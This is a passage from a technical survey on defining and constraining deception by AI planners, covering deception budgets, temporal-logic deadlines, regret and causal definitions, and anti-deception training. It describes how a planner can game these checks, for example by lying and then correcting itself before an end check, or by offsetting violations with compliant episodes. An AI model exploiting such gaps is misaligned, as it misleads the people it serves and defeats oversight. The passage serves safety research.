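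A planner that is unsure how far the observer trusts it could assign probabilities to several levels of trust and update them as it watches the observer. The remaining budget would then also be uncertain. To stay within the limit with probability one, the planner would have to meet it at every level of trust it considers possible, which means subtracting the largest plausible amount from the budget at each step. If the planner knows only that its estimate of each step's deduction is within ε of the true value, it can get the same protection over T steps by reducing its starting budget by Tε.

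Yu, Bae and Lee (2026), in *Learning Infinite-Horizon Average-Reward CMDPs via State Augmentation*, avoid this difficulty by assuming that the learner knows the constraint function exactly. The learner can then predict how each action will change the balance, and needs to learn only how the rest of the environment behaves. This assumption is reasonable when the constraint is on fuel but doubtful when it is on beliefs.

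### How hard it is to find the best plan

McMahan and Zhu show that a planner that tracks only the state, the step and the total cost so far can do as well as one that tracks the full history, and it never needs to randomise. Under a limit on the average cost, however, the best policy may have to choose at random, as the planner that lied with probability 0.9 did.

Finding this policy is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case quickly. It is NP-hard even with one state, two actions and no randomness, because the knapsack problem is a special case. With two limits, even finding a policy that meets both is NP-hard. The proof uses the problem of dividing a list of numbers into two groups with equal sums, where each action adds the next number to one of two totals, each with its own limit. If staying silent adds nothing to either total, a planner can always meet both limits by staying silent,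 but it may still be hard to work out which lies would bring the most reward.

The calculation is difficult when many different totals can arise. The two roads produce only three totals within the budget (0, 0.4 and 0.8), so that case is easy. When costs have many digits, the number of totals can double with every step. McMahan and Zhu round each cost down to a multiple of a small unit, which merges totals that are nearly equal. The resulting policy earns at least as much as the best policy that obeys the limit, and its total never exceeds the budget B by more than a chosen amount ε. If the number of limits is fixed and no single cost is enormous, the running time grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. In their tests, the exact method took about a minute for 15 steps, while the approximation handled 100 steps in about two seconds.

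A designer who cannot accept any overspending can run the same method with a budget of B − ε. The policy then stays within B, but it may earn much less, because a tiny change in the budget can make a valuable plan impossible. Suppose a helpful planner wants to share the sensor reading on a single day. With a budget of 0.8 it can do so, and the observer receives 9 on average, but with a budget of 0.79 it has to stay silent, and the observer receives 5. Reducing the budget to allow for errors in estimating belief can have the same effect.

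### Error cancellation during learning

A planner that learns by trial and error runs many episodes before it settles on a policy, and the observers in those episodes may be real people. Efroni, Mannor and Pirotta (2020), in *Exploration-Exploitation in Constrained MDPs*, define two ways to add up its violations. Let V_k be the expected total cost of the policy that the learner uses in episode k, and α the limit. With a single limit, over K episodes,

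signed violation = Σ (V_k − α)

positive-part violation = Σ max(0, V_k − α).

The signed sum lets an episode below the limit offset one above it, which the paper calls error cancellation. The positive-part sum counts only episodes above the limit. This literature calls both sums kinds of "regret", though neither measures what an observer loses.

Suppose the limit on expected excess error is 0.08 per episode. A policy that always lies and then corrects itself has an expected excess error of 0.8, which is 0.72 over the limit, and a silent policy is 0.08 under it. Nine silent episodes therefore cancel one lying episode in the signed violation. If a learner lies in its first 100 episodes and stays silent in the next 900, its signed violation is 100 × 0.72 − 900 × 0.08 = 0. Its positive-part violation is 72, and later silent episodes don't reduce it. The first 100 observers took the blocked road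 and received nothing. If the later observers were different people, the first 100 gained nothing from the learner's improvement.

Cancellation is a practical problem because popular algorithms can produce it. Lagrangian methods penalize the limited quantity, raising the penalty when the policy exceeds the limit and lowering it when the policy is within the limit. The policy can alternate between exceeding the limit and staying within it, so that it is safe on average but unsafe in half of all episodes. Efroni and colleagues proved that two algorithms based on linear programming keep the positive-part violation to roughly the square root of K. For two Lagrangian methods, they could bound only the signed sum, and they left open whether such methods could do better.

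*Cancellation-Free Regret Bounds for Lagrangian Approaches in Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Müller, Ramponi and colleagues, 2023) gave a partial answer. Its method also achieves a square-root bound on the positive part, but the learner must start with a policy known to be strictly within the limit and use it for a while before trying anything else. In the two-roads example, staying silent would be such a policy. *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs* (Müller, Alatur and colleagues, 2024) removed that requirement for the faster primal-dual Lagrangian methods, which adjust the policy and the Lagrange multiplier a little after each episode. It added terms that damp the swings. In simulations on a small random problem, the undamped algorithm kept violating the limit throughout the run, while the damped one settled down.

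The new bound is much weaker, since it grows as K^0.93. Any such bound limits the number of lying episodes, because each one adds 0.72 to the sum. Ignoring constants, a square-root bound allows about 139 lying episodes out of 10,000, or 1.4%. Halving the share of lying episodes would take four times as many episodes under a square-root bound, but more than 16,000 times as many with an exponent of 0.93. The algorithm did better in simulations than the new bound suggests.

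Even a good bound therefore permits deception early in training, as long as it becomes rare. Müller and colleagues (2024) point out that some violations are unavoidable without further assumptions, because a learner that knows nothing about its environment cannot tell that an action is unsafe until it has tried it. This argument is weak for lies, because a planner that knows the north road is open already knows that saying "south" would be false. It may still need experience to learn how strongly an ambiguous message will mislead someone.

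### Bounds from 2026

*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) reduces the positive-part violation to a nearly constant amount, so the bound on the number of lying episodes hardly grows with longer training. The learner starts with a stricter limit than the real one and relaxes it as it becomes more certain about the environment. This slows progress on the task, and the total shortfall in reward grows as K^(5/6). Sootla and colleagues had earlier tried a similar schedule in experiments, starting with a small budget and increasing it during training.

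*Toward Optimal Regret in Adversarial MDPs with Stochastic Hard Constraints* (2026) gives a method that starts from a safe policy and meets every limit in every episode with high probability. The bound on lost reward is inversely proportional to the starting policy's safety margin, so a policy barely within the limit gives a weak bound. *Rate-Optimal Algorithm for Adversarial Linear CMDPs* (2026) extends square-root bounds without cancellation to problems with too many states to list, if they have a suitable linear structure.

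*Cancellation-Free Constrained SquareCB for Safe Controller Selection* (Pandit, Ganguly and Ghosh, 2026) treats a simpler problem, in which the learner makes one choice per round. Its method recalculates the penalty on the limited quantity each round from current estimates, so complying in earlier rounds doesn't lower the penalty. In tests on a simulated quadrotor and a simulated building, violations were six to nine times lower than with methods that let past rounds affect the penalty.

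These bounds apply to a policy's expected cost, so a policy that lies in one episode out of ten still meets a limit of 0.08. To protect each observer, a designer also needs a limit on every trajectory, as in Sauté.

Adding a running balance of violations to the state is not enough if the learner can cancel an earlier violation later. Yu and colleagues track the signed violation over one long run, penalise the learner when the balance rises above zero and give a matching bonus when it falls back. These penalties and bonuses cancel, as in potential shaping, leaving only a penalty on the final balance. With a limit of 0.08 a day, a learner could lie once, stay silent for nine days and end with no penalty. The method achieves the best possible growth rate, the square root of the number of steps, but only for the signed sum of violations.

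### If the model of the observer is wrong

Sauté's guarantee then holds only for the errors that the planner calculates. If each calculation is within ε of the truth, the real total over T steps is at most d + Tε. Reducing the budget by Tε restores the original limit. The limit in McMahan and Zhu's approximation loosens in the same way, by the sum of its rounding error and the estimation error. Their guarantee about the planner's payoff no longer holds, because a small mistake about costs can make the best plan appear to exceed the limit.

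The learning bounds tolerate random errors, which tend to average out over many episodes, but not a consistent bias. Suppose the limit is 0.8 per episode and the learner always underestimates the observer's trust, as in the example with 95% reliability. A learner that lies and corrects itself every time would record no violations in 1,000 episodes, while the true positive-part violation reached 100. Pandit and colleagues require the true cost function to be among those the learner can consider. A learner that can vary the observer's level of trust could discover the 95% figure from accurate reports of belief, but one that assumes Bayesian updating might never correctly describe an observer who ignores evidence.

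A limit of zero is less sensitive to errors in the model of the observer. The planner may not say "south" whether it raises the belief error to 0.9 or 0.95, because the excess is positive either way. The model therefore needs to be right only about the direction in which a message moves the belief. The designer could apply this limit only to errors that the planner knows its message will cause, so that the planner can still give the honest sensor reading. A count of messages that the planner knows to be false requires no model of the observer, so its balance stays exact whatever the observer believes, but it still misses deception by true statements.

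## Deadlines for correcting a false belief

A deadline limits how long each false belief may last, unlike a deception budget, which limits the total error the planner may cause. The planner may mislead the observer as long as it corrects the belief by the deadline. The deadline can be defined by a number of steps or by something the observer does.

### Four rules in temporal logic

Linear temporal logic is a standard notation for rules about sequences of events. It adds operators about time to the ordinary "not" (¬), "or" (∨) and "if … then" (→). For any statements p and q:

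- G p means that p is true now and at every later step.
- F p means that p is true now or at some later step.
- X p means that p is true at the next step.
- p U q, read "p until q", means that q is true now or later, and p is true at every step before that.

*From Liveness to Promptness* (Kupferman, Piterman and Vardi, 2007) also discusses a bounded operator, F≤K, where F≤K p means that p is true now or within the next K steps. It is shorthand for nested uses of X, so F≤2 p is the same as p ∨ X(p ∨ X p).

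Let f be true at any step where the belief error is above 0.5, meaning the observer thinks the false alternative is more likely. Let d be true at any step where the observer makes a decision.

| Rule | Formula |
|---|---|
| The observer never has a false belief | G ¬f |
| The planner eventually corrects every false belief | G(f → F ¬f) |
| The planner corrects every false belief within K steps | G(f → F≤K ¬f) |
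| The planner corrects every false belief before the observer's next decision | G(f → (¬d U ¬f)) |

The first rule is a per-step limit of 0.5. The second requires every false belief to be corrected eventually, which can be checked at the last step. Temporal logic usually describes runs that never stop, and *Defining Liveness* (Alpern and Schneider, 1985) models a finite run by repeating its last state forever. An observer that is wrong at the last step therefore stays wrong forever, which breaks the second rule. If the observer is right at the last step, the planner has corrected every earlier false belief, however late.

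### Finding a violation before the episode ends

Alpern and Schneider distinguish safety properties, which require that some "bad thing" never happens, from liveness properties, which require that some "good thing" eventually does. A property is a safety property if every run that violates it reaches a point after which no continuation can make the whole run satisfy it. A property is a liveness property if every unfinished run can be continued so that the whole run satisfies it.

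The rule that a false belief must be "eventually corrected" is a liveness property. Even if the observer has been wrong for 1,000 steps, the planner could still correct the belief at the next step, so an auditor reading the log cannot say that the planner has broken the rule. The same is true at every point before the end, so the auditor can never use the rule to step in while the observer is still misled.

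A fixed deadline is a safety property because nothing that happens later can undo a violation. If K is 2, three false steps in a row break the rule. Henzinger (1992) argues more generally in *Sooner Is Safer Than Later* that a promise to respond within a certain time behaves much more like a safety property than a promise to respond eventually. A monitor for the two-step deadline needs only a counter that increases by one at each false step, resets to zero when the belief is no longer false, and triggers an alarm at three.

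Kupferman and colleagues observe that designers who write "eventually" tend to have some limit in mind. A limit follows automatically if the planner and observer together have only n possible states and the planner is certain to correct every false belief eventually. The planner must then correct each false belief within n steps, because a longer wait would pass through the same state twice and could therefore go on forever. But n may be enormous, and the observer may have to decide long before n steps have passed.

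Software can already monitor language models in this way. *SoK* (2026), a survey of formal methods for information integrity, describes TemporalGuard, a system that treats a conversation as a sequence of events and checks it against rules written in past-time temporal logic. That logic can express "an alarm goes off within k steps" but not a limit on a rate over a moving window, which requires arithmetic. Deadlines are therefore easier to monitor than most budgets. AGENT-C, the system in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), goes further by restricting what the model can generate, and it achieved 100% conformance with its rules on several benchmarks. Using either system for the four rules would first require an estimate of f, because the log does not include the observer's belief.

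The fourth rule combines a safety property and a liveness property, as Alpern and Schneider show for "until" in general. The safety part is G(d → ¬f), which means the observer never makes a decision while it has a false belief. The liveness part is that the planner eventually corrects every false belief. The safety part sets the deadline, but without the liveness part a planner could leave the observer misled indefinitely by keeping it from ever deciding.

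### Which deadline protects the observer

The planner on the two roads has a different best plan under each rule. The last row of the table adds a stricter version of the decision rule, which requires a belief error of at most 0.1 whenever the observer decides.

| Rule | Planner's best permitted plan | Planner's payoff | Observer's payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never a false belief | Stays silent | 3 on average | 5 on average |
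| Eventually corrected | Says "south", shows the record at step 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Corrected within two steps | Says "south", shows the record at step 3 | 5 | 0 |
| Corrected within one step | Stays silent | 3 on average | 5 on average |
| Corrected before the next decision | Stays silent | 3 on average | 5 on average |
| Error of at most 0.1 at the decision | Shows the record at step 1 | −1 | 10 |

The two-step deadline fails because the observer commits one step after the planner misleads it, before the correction is due. A one-step deadline prevents the lie because the planner cannot correct it at step 2.

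Giving the observer longer to decide would not make the two-step deadline safe. If the observer committed at step 10 and the planner could speak at any step, the planner would wait until step 9 to lie, then correct the belief at step 11. A deadline also doesn't limit how many times the planner can lie. As with evening checks, the planner could mislead a daily traveller every day and still correct each false belief in time.

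A one-step deadline, on the other hand, forbids a lot of harmless simplification. The teacher who leaves elliptical orbits for a later lesson would break it, but would satisfy the decision rule as long as the pupils don't need the shape of an orbit before then. The decision rule therefore permits long false beliefs that affect no decision and forbids short ones that do, which no choice of K can achieve. On the belief view of deception, the decision rule is too lenient, because a lie is still wrong even if the planner corrects it before the decision.

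Like a per-step limit, the decision rule would forbid the planner from sharing a genuine sensor reading that might be wrong, unless the designer applied the rule only to beliefs the planner knows are false.

The stricter limit of 0.1 also rules out silence, so it requires informing the observer as well as not misleading it.

### Opacity

Opacity, a well-developed concept in the theory of discrete-event systems, has a similar time window. This theory models machines that move between states as events occur. Some states are secret, and an observer who knows how the system works sees only some of the events. The system is opaque if the observer can never be sure that it was in a secret state.

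In K-step opacity, this has to remain true for a while after the system visits the secret state. Yang and Yin (2020), in *Secure Your Intention*, define it as follows. Let s be the events up to a visit to a secret state and t the events after it, and let obs(s) be the part of s that the observer sees. The system is K-step opaque if, for every such s and t with at most K visible events in t, there is another possible run s′t′ with

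obs(s′) = obs(s) and obs(t′) = obs(t),

where s′ ends in a state that is not secret. If K is 0, the observer must be unable to tell that the system is in a secret state now. In infinite-step opacity, the condition holds for every K, so the observer can never work it out, even in hindsight.

*K-Step Opacity in Discrete Event Systems* (Balun and Masopust, 2021) gives a small example. Event a takes the system either to state 2, which is secret, or to state 4, which is not. Event b can happen immediately in state 2, but in state 4 event c has to happen first. An observer who has seen only a cannot tell the two states apart. If the observer then sees b without c, they know the system was in state 2 one step earlier, so the system is zero-step opaque but not one-step opaque. If c is invisible, seeing a and then b is consistent with both states, and the system is one-step opaque.

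The idea of learning about the past from later evidence applies directly to corrections. When the planner shows the record at step 3, the observer learns which road was open at step 2, when it chose. But opacity counts the observer's later observations, not elapsed time. A deadline for corrections should not do the same, because a planner could then postpone it by giving the observer nothing to observe.

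Opacity requires a secret to stay hidden for K observations, whereas a deadline requires the truth to come out within K steps. Diagnosability, the requirement that an observer be able to detect faults, is closer to a deadline. *A General Language-Based Framework for Specifying and Verifying Notions of Opacity* (Wintenberg, Blischke and colleagues, 2021) expresses both opacity and diagnosability in the same framework. The paper also distinguishes an observer who cannot tell when a secret visit happened from one who cannot tell whether one happened at all. Corrections need a similar distinction. A planner that admits that one of its last three messages was false, without saying which, has revealed the deception but may not have corrected the belief.

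The biggest difference is that opacity keeps an observer uncertain rather than wrong. The observer in this theory keeps a list of every state consistent with what it has seen, which always includes the true state. The naive observer in the two-road example can instead become 90% confident in the wrong road. Opacity does not distinguish this from the 50% confidence the observer would have after silence, because the north road remains possible in both cases. *From Legible to Inscrutable Trajectories* (Yammanuru, Lusardi and colleagues, 2026) treats these as two strategies for a robot that wants to hide its destination. The robot can head for a decoy, which makes the observer wrong, or keep several destinations equally likely, which leaves the observer unsure.

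### Giving more weight to early beliefs

A designer who doesn't want a fixed deadline can reward the planner for informing the observer early. Robotics has a measure for this called legibility. *Legibility and Predictability of Robot Motion* (Dragan, Lee and Srinivasa, 2013) distinguishes it from predictability. A robot arm that reaches straight for one of two neighbouring objects moves predictably, but someone watching cannot tell which object it is reaching for until late in the motion. If the arm first swings away from the other object, its path is less expected but its goal is clear sooner.

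Dragan and Srinivasa (2014), in *Integrating human observer inferences into robot motion planning*, score a path by the probability that the observer gives the true goal at each moment, averaged with more weight on earlier moments. They suggest T − t as the weight at time t, and Yammanuru and colleagues still use it. In terms of belief error, with separate steps, the score is

legibility = Σ (T − t)(1 − e_t) / Σ (T − t), summed over t = 1, …, T.

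Dragan and Srinivasa tested the idea by showing people videos of a dot, a robot or a human hand moving toward an object and asking them to stop the video as soon as they knew which object it was. Wrong guesses scored zero, and correct guesses scored higher the earlier they came. Scores averaged 6.75 for legible motion and 5.73 for predictable motion, compared with 2.5 for random guessing. Too much exaggeration made people less confident about what the robot was doing, so Dragan and Srinivasa also limited how far a path could depart from the expected one.

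On the two roads, the weights at steps 1, 2 and 3 are 2, 1 and 0. The lie scores 0.1 whether or not the planner corrects it at step 3, because the weight at that step is 0. Silence scores 0.5, and showing the record at step 1 scores 1. If a designer adds λ times this score to the planner's payoff, the planner stops lying once λ passes 7.5 and shows the record at step 1 once λ passes 8. None of the three measures from the study of deceptive dialogue could achieve that at any value of λ.

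This works so well because the decision comes early. Suppose instead that the episode lasts ten steps, the planner learns which road is open only at step 8, and the observer commits at step 9. A lie at step 8 now reduces the score only from 0.5 to about 0.47, and λ would have to exceed 112.5 to make silence more attractive than lying. *Probabilistic Plan Legibility with Off-the-shelf Planners* (Persiani and Hellström, 2026) allows any set of weights that add up to one, so the designer could put all the weight on step 9. The lie would then score 0.1 and silence 0.5, and a λ above 7.5 would again be enough. But the designer would have to know when the observer will decide, just as for the decision rule, and a large enough gain from lying could still outweigh the incentive to stay silent.

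### Decisions that are continuous or hidden

Some observers make decisions continuously. A driver following spoken directions is always adjusting the steering and speed, so d is true at every step and G(d → ¬f) becomes G ¬f, the per-step rule. The per-step rule also applies if the planner cannot see when the observer decides. Someone who has received a report may act on it at any moment, so a planner that must guarantee compliance has to treat every step as a possible decision.

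*Legible Shared Autonomy* (2026) takes a similar approach for robots that people steer with some automatic help. Scoring a complete path in advance does not work when the user's next input is unpredictable, so the method scores each action when the robot chooses it.

A designer who can tolerate some risk could use a chance constraint, which limits the probability that a false belief affects a decision instead of forbidding every false belief. If the observer has a 10% chance of deciding at each step, a false belief that lasts two steps affects a decision with probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. This estimate is only safe if the planner is no better than the designer at predicting when the observer will decide. Otherwise, the planner would create false beliefs at the steps where a decision was likely.

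A safer rule would have the observer announce important decisions in advance and require the planner to correct any relevant false belief before the observer goes ahead. This suits a payment or an irrevocable choice of road. It does not cover choices the observer hardly notices making, such as ceasing to look at road signs because it already believes the south road is open, yet the law can treat a failure to act as reliance too. Counting every such choice as a decision would bring back the per-step rule. Excluding them all would let the planner mislead the observer until just before the announcement, when the observer may already have passed the only sign.

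## Defining deception by what the observer does while misled

A rule that checks the observer's belief at each decision is based on the idea that false beliefs matter because people act on them. Two groups of researchers use this idea to define deception. One group measures how much the observer loses by acting on what the planner tells it. The other asks whether the planner used a false belief to bring about the observer's choice.

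### Deception as a loss

The first definition comes from Abdulhai, Caroll and colleagues' *Defining Deception in Decision Making* (2024). In their example, a seller named Sam describes a house to Luca, who then decides whether to sign up for a showing. They give several reasons not to judge Sam's statements one by one. Sam may not have time to tell the whole truth, a true statement can mislead, and a false one can bring a mistaken listener closer to the truth or lead to an action that better suits the listener's own goals. So they measure regret, which compares the reward Luca gets after listening to Sam with the reward Luca would have got by acting on prior beliefs.

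Their printed formula is positive when the speaker has helped the listener, but their explanation uses the opposite sign, with positive regret for a deceptive speaker, negative for an altruistic one and zero for a neutral one. Following the explanation,

loss = Σ E[r(s, a_t), acting on b_0] − Σ E[r(s, a_t), acting on b_t],

where both sums run over all steps, r is the observer's reward, s is the true state, a_t is the observer's action, b_0 is its prior belief and b_t is its belief at step t.

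On the two roads, an observer that acts on its prior receives 5 on average, and one that knows the truth receives 10. Either value could serve as the baseline.

| What the planner does | Observer's payoff | Loss against the prior | Loss against the truth |
|---|---|---|---|
| Says "south", never corrects | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Says "south", shows the record at step 3 | 0 | 5 | 10 |
| Stays silent throughout | 5 on average | 0 | 5 |
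| Shows the record at step 1 | 10 | −5 | 0 |

The correction at step 3 doesn't reduce the loss, because the observer has already made its only choice. The two loss columns always differ by 5, the value to this observer of knowing the truth, so they rank the plans in the same order. The choice of baseline only affects whether silence counts as harmful, since silence causes no loss compared with the prior but a loss of 5 compared with the truth. The truth is therefore a suitable baseline for someone with a right to be told, such as a tax adviser's client, but a demanding one for a stranger.

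Suppose a designer subtracts λ times the loss from the planner's payoff. With either baseline, the planner stops lying once λ passes 0.6 and shows the record at step 1 once λ passes 0.8.

However, as with signed costs, help at one decision can offset harm at another. If the planner shows the record early one day and lies the next, the losses measured against the prior are −5 and 5, so the planner counts as neutral. Measured against the truth, the losses are 0 and 10, so nothing offsets the lie. A designer who prefers the prior as a baseline could assess each decision separately and ignore negative losses.

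The loss also doesn't depend on what the planner knew. The observer loses 5 when a planner says "south" because its record is out of date, the same as when a planner lies. Averaging the loss helps when the planner's evidence is usually right. For example, sharing the 90% reliable sensor reading gains the observer 4 on average, though the observer still loses 5 whenever the reading is wrong.

*ℵ-IPOMDP* (2024) uses another baseline, a victim that reasons deeply enough to see through the bluff. The real victim can never learn what that baseline victim would have received, so the method approximates the loss as the difference between the reward the real victim expected and the reward it got. The misled observer on the two roads expects 9 and receives 0. An observer that follows a wrong sensor reading has the same shortfall, so one episode is not enough to tell a lie from bad luck. Many episodes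 are enough, because an observer given honest readings receives the expected 9 on average, while one that is lied to receives nothing.

### How the loss compares with people's ratings

The observer's reward can include whatever the designer thinks the observer cares about. Abdulhai and colleagues (2024) tried two versions, the reward from the task and the accuracy of the listener's beliefs. They asked 50 people to each rate how deceptive a speaker was, from 1 to 5, in ten random interactions from each of three scenarios, which gave 1,500 ratings. They also used regression to combine the two versions, and had three language models rate the interactions.

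| Scenario | Task loss | Belief loss | Combined | GPT-4's ratings |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seller and house buyer | 0.34 | 0.67 | 0.70 | 0.19 |
| Nutritionist and patient | 0.17 | 0.25 | 0.37 | 0.16 |
| Small talk between colleagues | 0.26 | 0.37 | 0.48 | 0.19 |

The numbers are correlations with the human ratings. GPT-4, now long out of date, did best of the three language models in every scenario.

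Belief loss matched people's ratings better than task loss did, which is some evidence against a definition based only on what the observer loses by acting. The combination did better still, but this is limited evidence in its favor, because a regression fitted to a set of ratings will match those ratings at least as well as either of its inputs alone. For the house sale, the combination improved the correlation by only 0.03. In the study's model, the speaker sends a message and the listener then acts, so we cannot infer from the ratings what people think of a lie that the speaker corrects after the listener has acted.

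### Deception in a causal diagram

The other definition uses structural causal games, which are diagrams of a game in which arrows show what affects what. They contain chance events (such as which road is open), decisions and payoffs. An arrow into a decision represents something the agent knows when it decides. Ward, Toni and Belardinelli (2023), in *Defining Deception in Structural Causal Games*, use these diagrams to turn Carson's definition of deception into conditions on behaviour. An agent S deceives a target T about a proposition φ if

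1. S intends to bring about T's decision;
2. T believes φ, and φ is false;
3. S does not believe φ.

In the main example, S has an army that is strong nine times in ten, and T wants to attack only if it is weak. S gains 2 if T does not attack, and another 1 for defending with a strong army or retreating with a weak one. T attacks any army that retreats. With a weak army, S therefore gets 1 by retreating and 2 by defending, so S always defends and T never attacks. In one game out of ten, the army is weak and S has deceived T.

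Belief here means acceptance, which people show by how they act. T believes φ if it acts as though it knew φ was true and would have acted differently had it known φ was false. The observer that takes the south road after hearing "south" meets both conditions. With this definition, we don't have to decide what belief error counts as a false belief, because the observer's payoffs determine when it acts on one.

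But acceptance can also attribute beliefs to observers who are only guessing. Suppose an observer has heard nothing and tosses a coin to choose a road. Half the time it will take the south road, as it would if it knew that road was open. Judged by that action alone, it has a false belief, even though it gives each road a 50% chance. One could exclude this case by attributing the belief only if the observer would take the south road however the coin landed. Ward and colleagues acknowledge that treating belief as all or nothing may be less precise than using a continuous measure.

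### Testing what the planner intended

A planner intends a result of its action if it would no longer want to take that action were the result going to happen anyway. Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, illustrate this test with Bob, who burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car in the process. If Bob were going to get the money anyway, he would no longer want to start the fire, so he intended to get the money. If the car were going to burn anyway, he would still want to start the fire, so he did not intend to destroy it.

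To apply the test to the two roads, we imagine that the observer will take the south road whatever the planner does. Silence would then earn the planner 6, the same as lying, so the planner lied in order to cause the wrong turn. The answer is the same for a planner that corrects its lie at step 3 to pass an end check. If the wrong turn were guaranteed, staying silent and then showing the record would earn 5, the same as the corrected lie.

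Now suppose the planner gains nothing from the wrong turn but receives a fee for repeating an advertiser's message that the south road is open. It knows the message is false and will mislead the observer. Even if the observer were certain to take the wrong turn anyway, the planner would still prefer to send the message, because it would lose the fee by staying silent. The wrong turn is therefore a side effect, and the planner has not deceived anyone under this definition, although the observer loses as much as before. Under some legal tests, side effects that are almost certain count as intended, and a rule meant to protect observers should probably treat them the same way.

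One can also apply the test without knowing an agent's goals, by guaranteeing an outcome and seeing whether the agent's behaviour changes. When a user told GPT-4 they thought they were having a heart attack and asked about chewing aspirin, it told them to call for emergency help and not to treat themselves. When the user added that an ambulance was on its way, it recommended aspirin. Ward and colleagues infer that GPT-4 intended its first answer to get the user an ambulance. But the test can give the wrong result. GPT-4 translated instructions for making an explosive, then refused when the user claimed to already know how to make it. Applied naively, the test implies that GPT-4 had translated the instructions so that the user would know how to make the explosive.

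Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, gives another reason for caution. A program could toss one coin to decide whether to trade on inside information and another to decide whether to admit it. A quarter of the time it would trade and then deny having done so, but the denial would have nothing to do with misleading anyone. Shkolnikov suggests testing whether a model favours false reports more when they bring it an advantage. For the planner, one could remove the gain of 6 and see whether it still says "south".

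Some researchers define deception without reference to intention. *AI Deception* (2025) defines a signal as deceptive if it systematically creates false beliefs that change the receiver's actions in the signaller's favour. Fallis and Lewis (2017) explain in *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling* that several researchers adopted broader definitions to cover animals such as fireflies, which have evolved to mislead predators or prey without intending anything. Martínez objects in *Deception as Cooperation* that functional theories also classify some fully cooperative signalling as deceptive, even when it exploits nobody.

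### How a decision fixes the time

In a causal diagram of the two roads, an arrow runs from the planner's message at step 1 to the observer's choice at step 2. No arrow runs from the record at step 3 to that choice, because the record comes later. Showing the record can change the observer's final belief, but not the belief it acted on, so the planner has still deceived it. The definition doesn't need a deadline or a checkpoint because the observer's choice sets the time at which its belief matters.

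Ward, Toni and Belardinelli's earlier paper, *A Causal Perspective on AI Deception in Games* (2022), covers games with several decisions. They define an incentive to deceive by adding an arrow from the truth to one of the target's decisions and checking whether that decision would change. A change in one decision is enough, so honesty at other times does not remove the incentive. If the target already sees the truth before every decision, nobody has an incentive to deceive it about that fact.

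The 2022 definition is wider than the later one and does not require the signaller to know the truth. In one example, an AI system whose goal is to prevent a nuclear launch blocks an intelligence report it has not read, because a human commander who thinks an attack is unlikely won't launch without the report. A planner that covers a road sign without reading it would be a milder example. A loss measured against the prior does not capture these cases, and neither did excess error.

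Timing is harder to account for when defining intention. Ward and colleagues' 2024 definition covers only a single decision by the agent, though that decision can be the choice of a whole policy. This works for a planner that decides at the start to lie and correct itself later. But a planner that discovers its own honest mistake and keeps quiet changes its intention partway through the episode, and Ward and colleagues leave agents that make several decisions to future work.

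### Training a planner not to deceive

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) compared two ways of using the 2023 definition in training. One removes the causal path through which deception benefits the agent. This method comes from *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), which trains an agent as if its actions could not influence some "delicate" part of the environment. Here that part is the target's decision, so during training the signaller's choice has no effect on what the target does.

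The other method, shielding, starts with a policy known to be safe. When training finds a policy that scores higher, the shield checks it against the definition of deception in every possible setting. The agent adopts the new policy only if it passes.

Both methods worked in the army game. With no path to the target's decision, S's only incentive was to do what suited its strength, so it learned to retreat when weak. The results differed in the other game, where S sees a number from 0 to 2 and T has to bet on it after seeing S's signal. S usually gains when T bets correctly, but one time in ten it gains more if T bets on the next number instead.

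| Method | Army game | Number game |
|---|---|---|
| No safeguard | Deceptive | Deceptive |
| Removing the causal path | Best honest policy | Not deceptive, but learns nothing useful |
| Shielding | Best honest policy | Best honest policy |

In the number game, S can gain only by influencing T, so removing the path left S with no reason to prefer any signal. The same would happen in the two-road example, where a planner trained without the path would expect 3 whether it said "south" or stayed silent, since neither reduces its payoff. It would have no reason to lie or to avoid lying, and it would never give up 1 to show the record. A shield that started from silence would reject both lying plans, so the planner would stay silent and the observer would receive 5.

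These are proofs of concept. Each game has one time step, and the target's policy is fixed. The shield checks every setting, which would soon become impractical in a longer episode. Nobody has shown that either method can handle a planner that lies at one step and corrects itself at another.

### Where the definitions disagree

The variations below on the two-road example show which cases count as deception under each definition. The table includes losses only up to the end of the episode.

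| Case | Loss against the prior | Loss against the truth | Deception under the 2023 definition? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The observer would take the south road anyway | 0 | 0 | No |
| A false message leads the observer to the open road | −5 | 0 | Yes |
| A lie stops the observer from waiting | 8 | 10 | Yes |
| A lie makes the observer wait | 2 | 2 | No |
| The harm comes after the episode | 0 | 0 | Yes |
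| The observer never acts | 0 | 0 | No |

In the first case, the observer has to collect a friend on the south road, so it would go that way even if it knew the road was blocked further on. The lie causes it no loss, and its behaviour does not show that it accepted anything false. A coin-tossing observer is harder to classify. If the planner had stayed silent, the observer would still have taken the south road half the time. In those episodes it loses nothing compared with acting on its prior, but 10 compared with acting on the truth. The planner's intention also depends on the comparison. Compared with staying silent, the planner did not cause the wrong turn in those episodes, but compared with disclosing early, it did.

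A falsehood can improve a choice when it cancels another mistake. Suppose the north road is open, but the observer has mixed up the two roads and will drive north when it means to drive south. A helpful planner that cannot explain the mix-up says "south", and the observer takes the open road. The observer's loss is negative, so the planner is altruistic under the 2024 definition, but it is deceptive under the 2023 definition because it used a false belief to bring about the observer's choice. Ward and colleagues proved in 2022 that truthfulness is always best for a target that makes the best use of what it knows, if the signaller affects the target's payoff only through the target's decision. Their result doesn't cover this observer, which fails to make the best use of what it knows.

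For the two cases about waiting, suppose the observer can give up 2 of its reward at step 2 to wait for a public notice showing which road is open. After silence, it waits and receives 8. After the lie, it expects 9 from setting off at once, so it doesn't wait, and it receives nothing. The lie therefore reduces its reward by 8, whereas the calculated loss would be 5 in a model without the option to wait.

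Suppose an observer starts out 90% sure that the north road is open. If it hears nothing, it sets off at once and receives 10. The message "south" reduces its confidence to 50%, so it waits and receives 8. The lie has lost it 2, but it never acted as though the south road was open, so under the 2023 definition the planner has not deceived it. The loss is a better test of deception here, because raising doubts is an effective way to delay someone.

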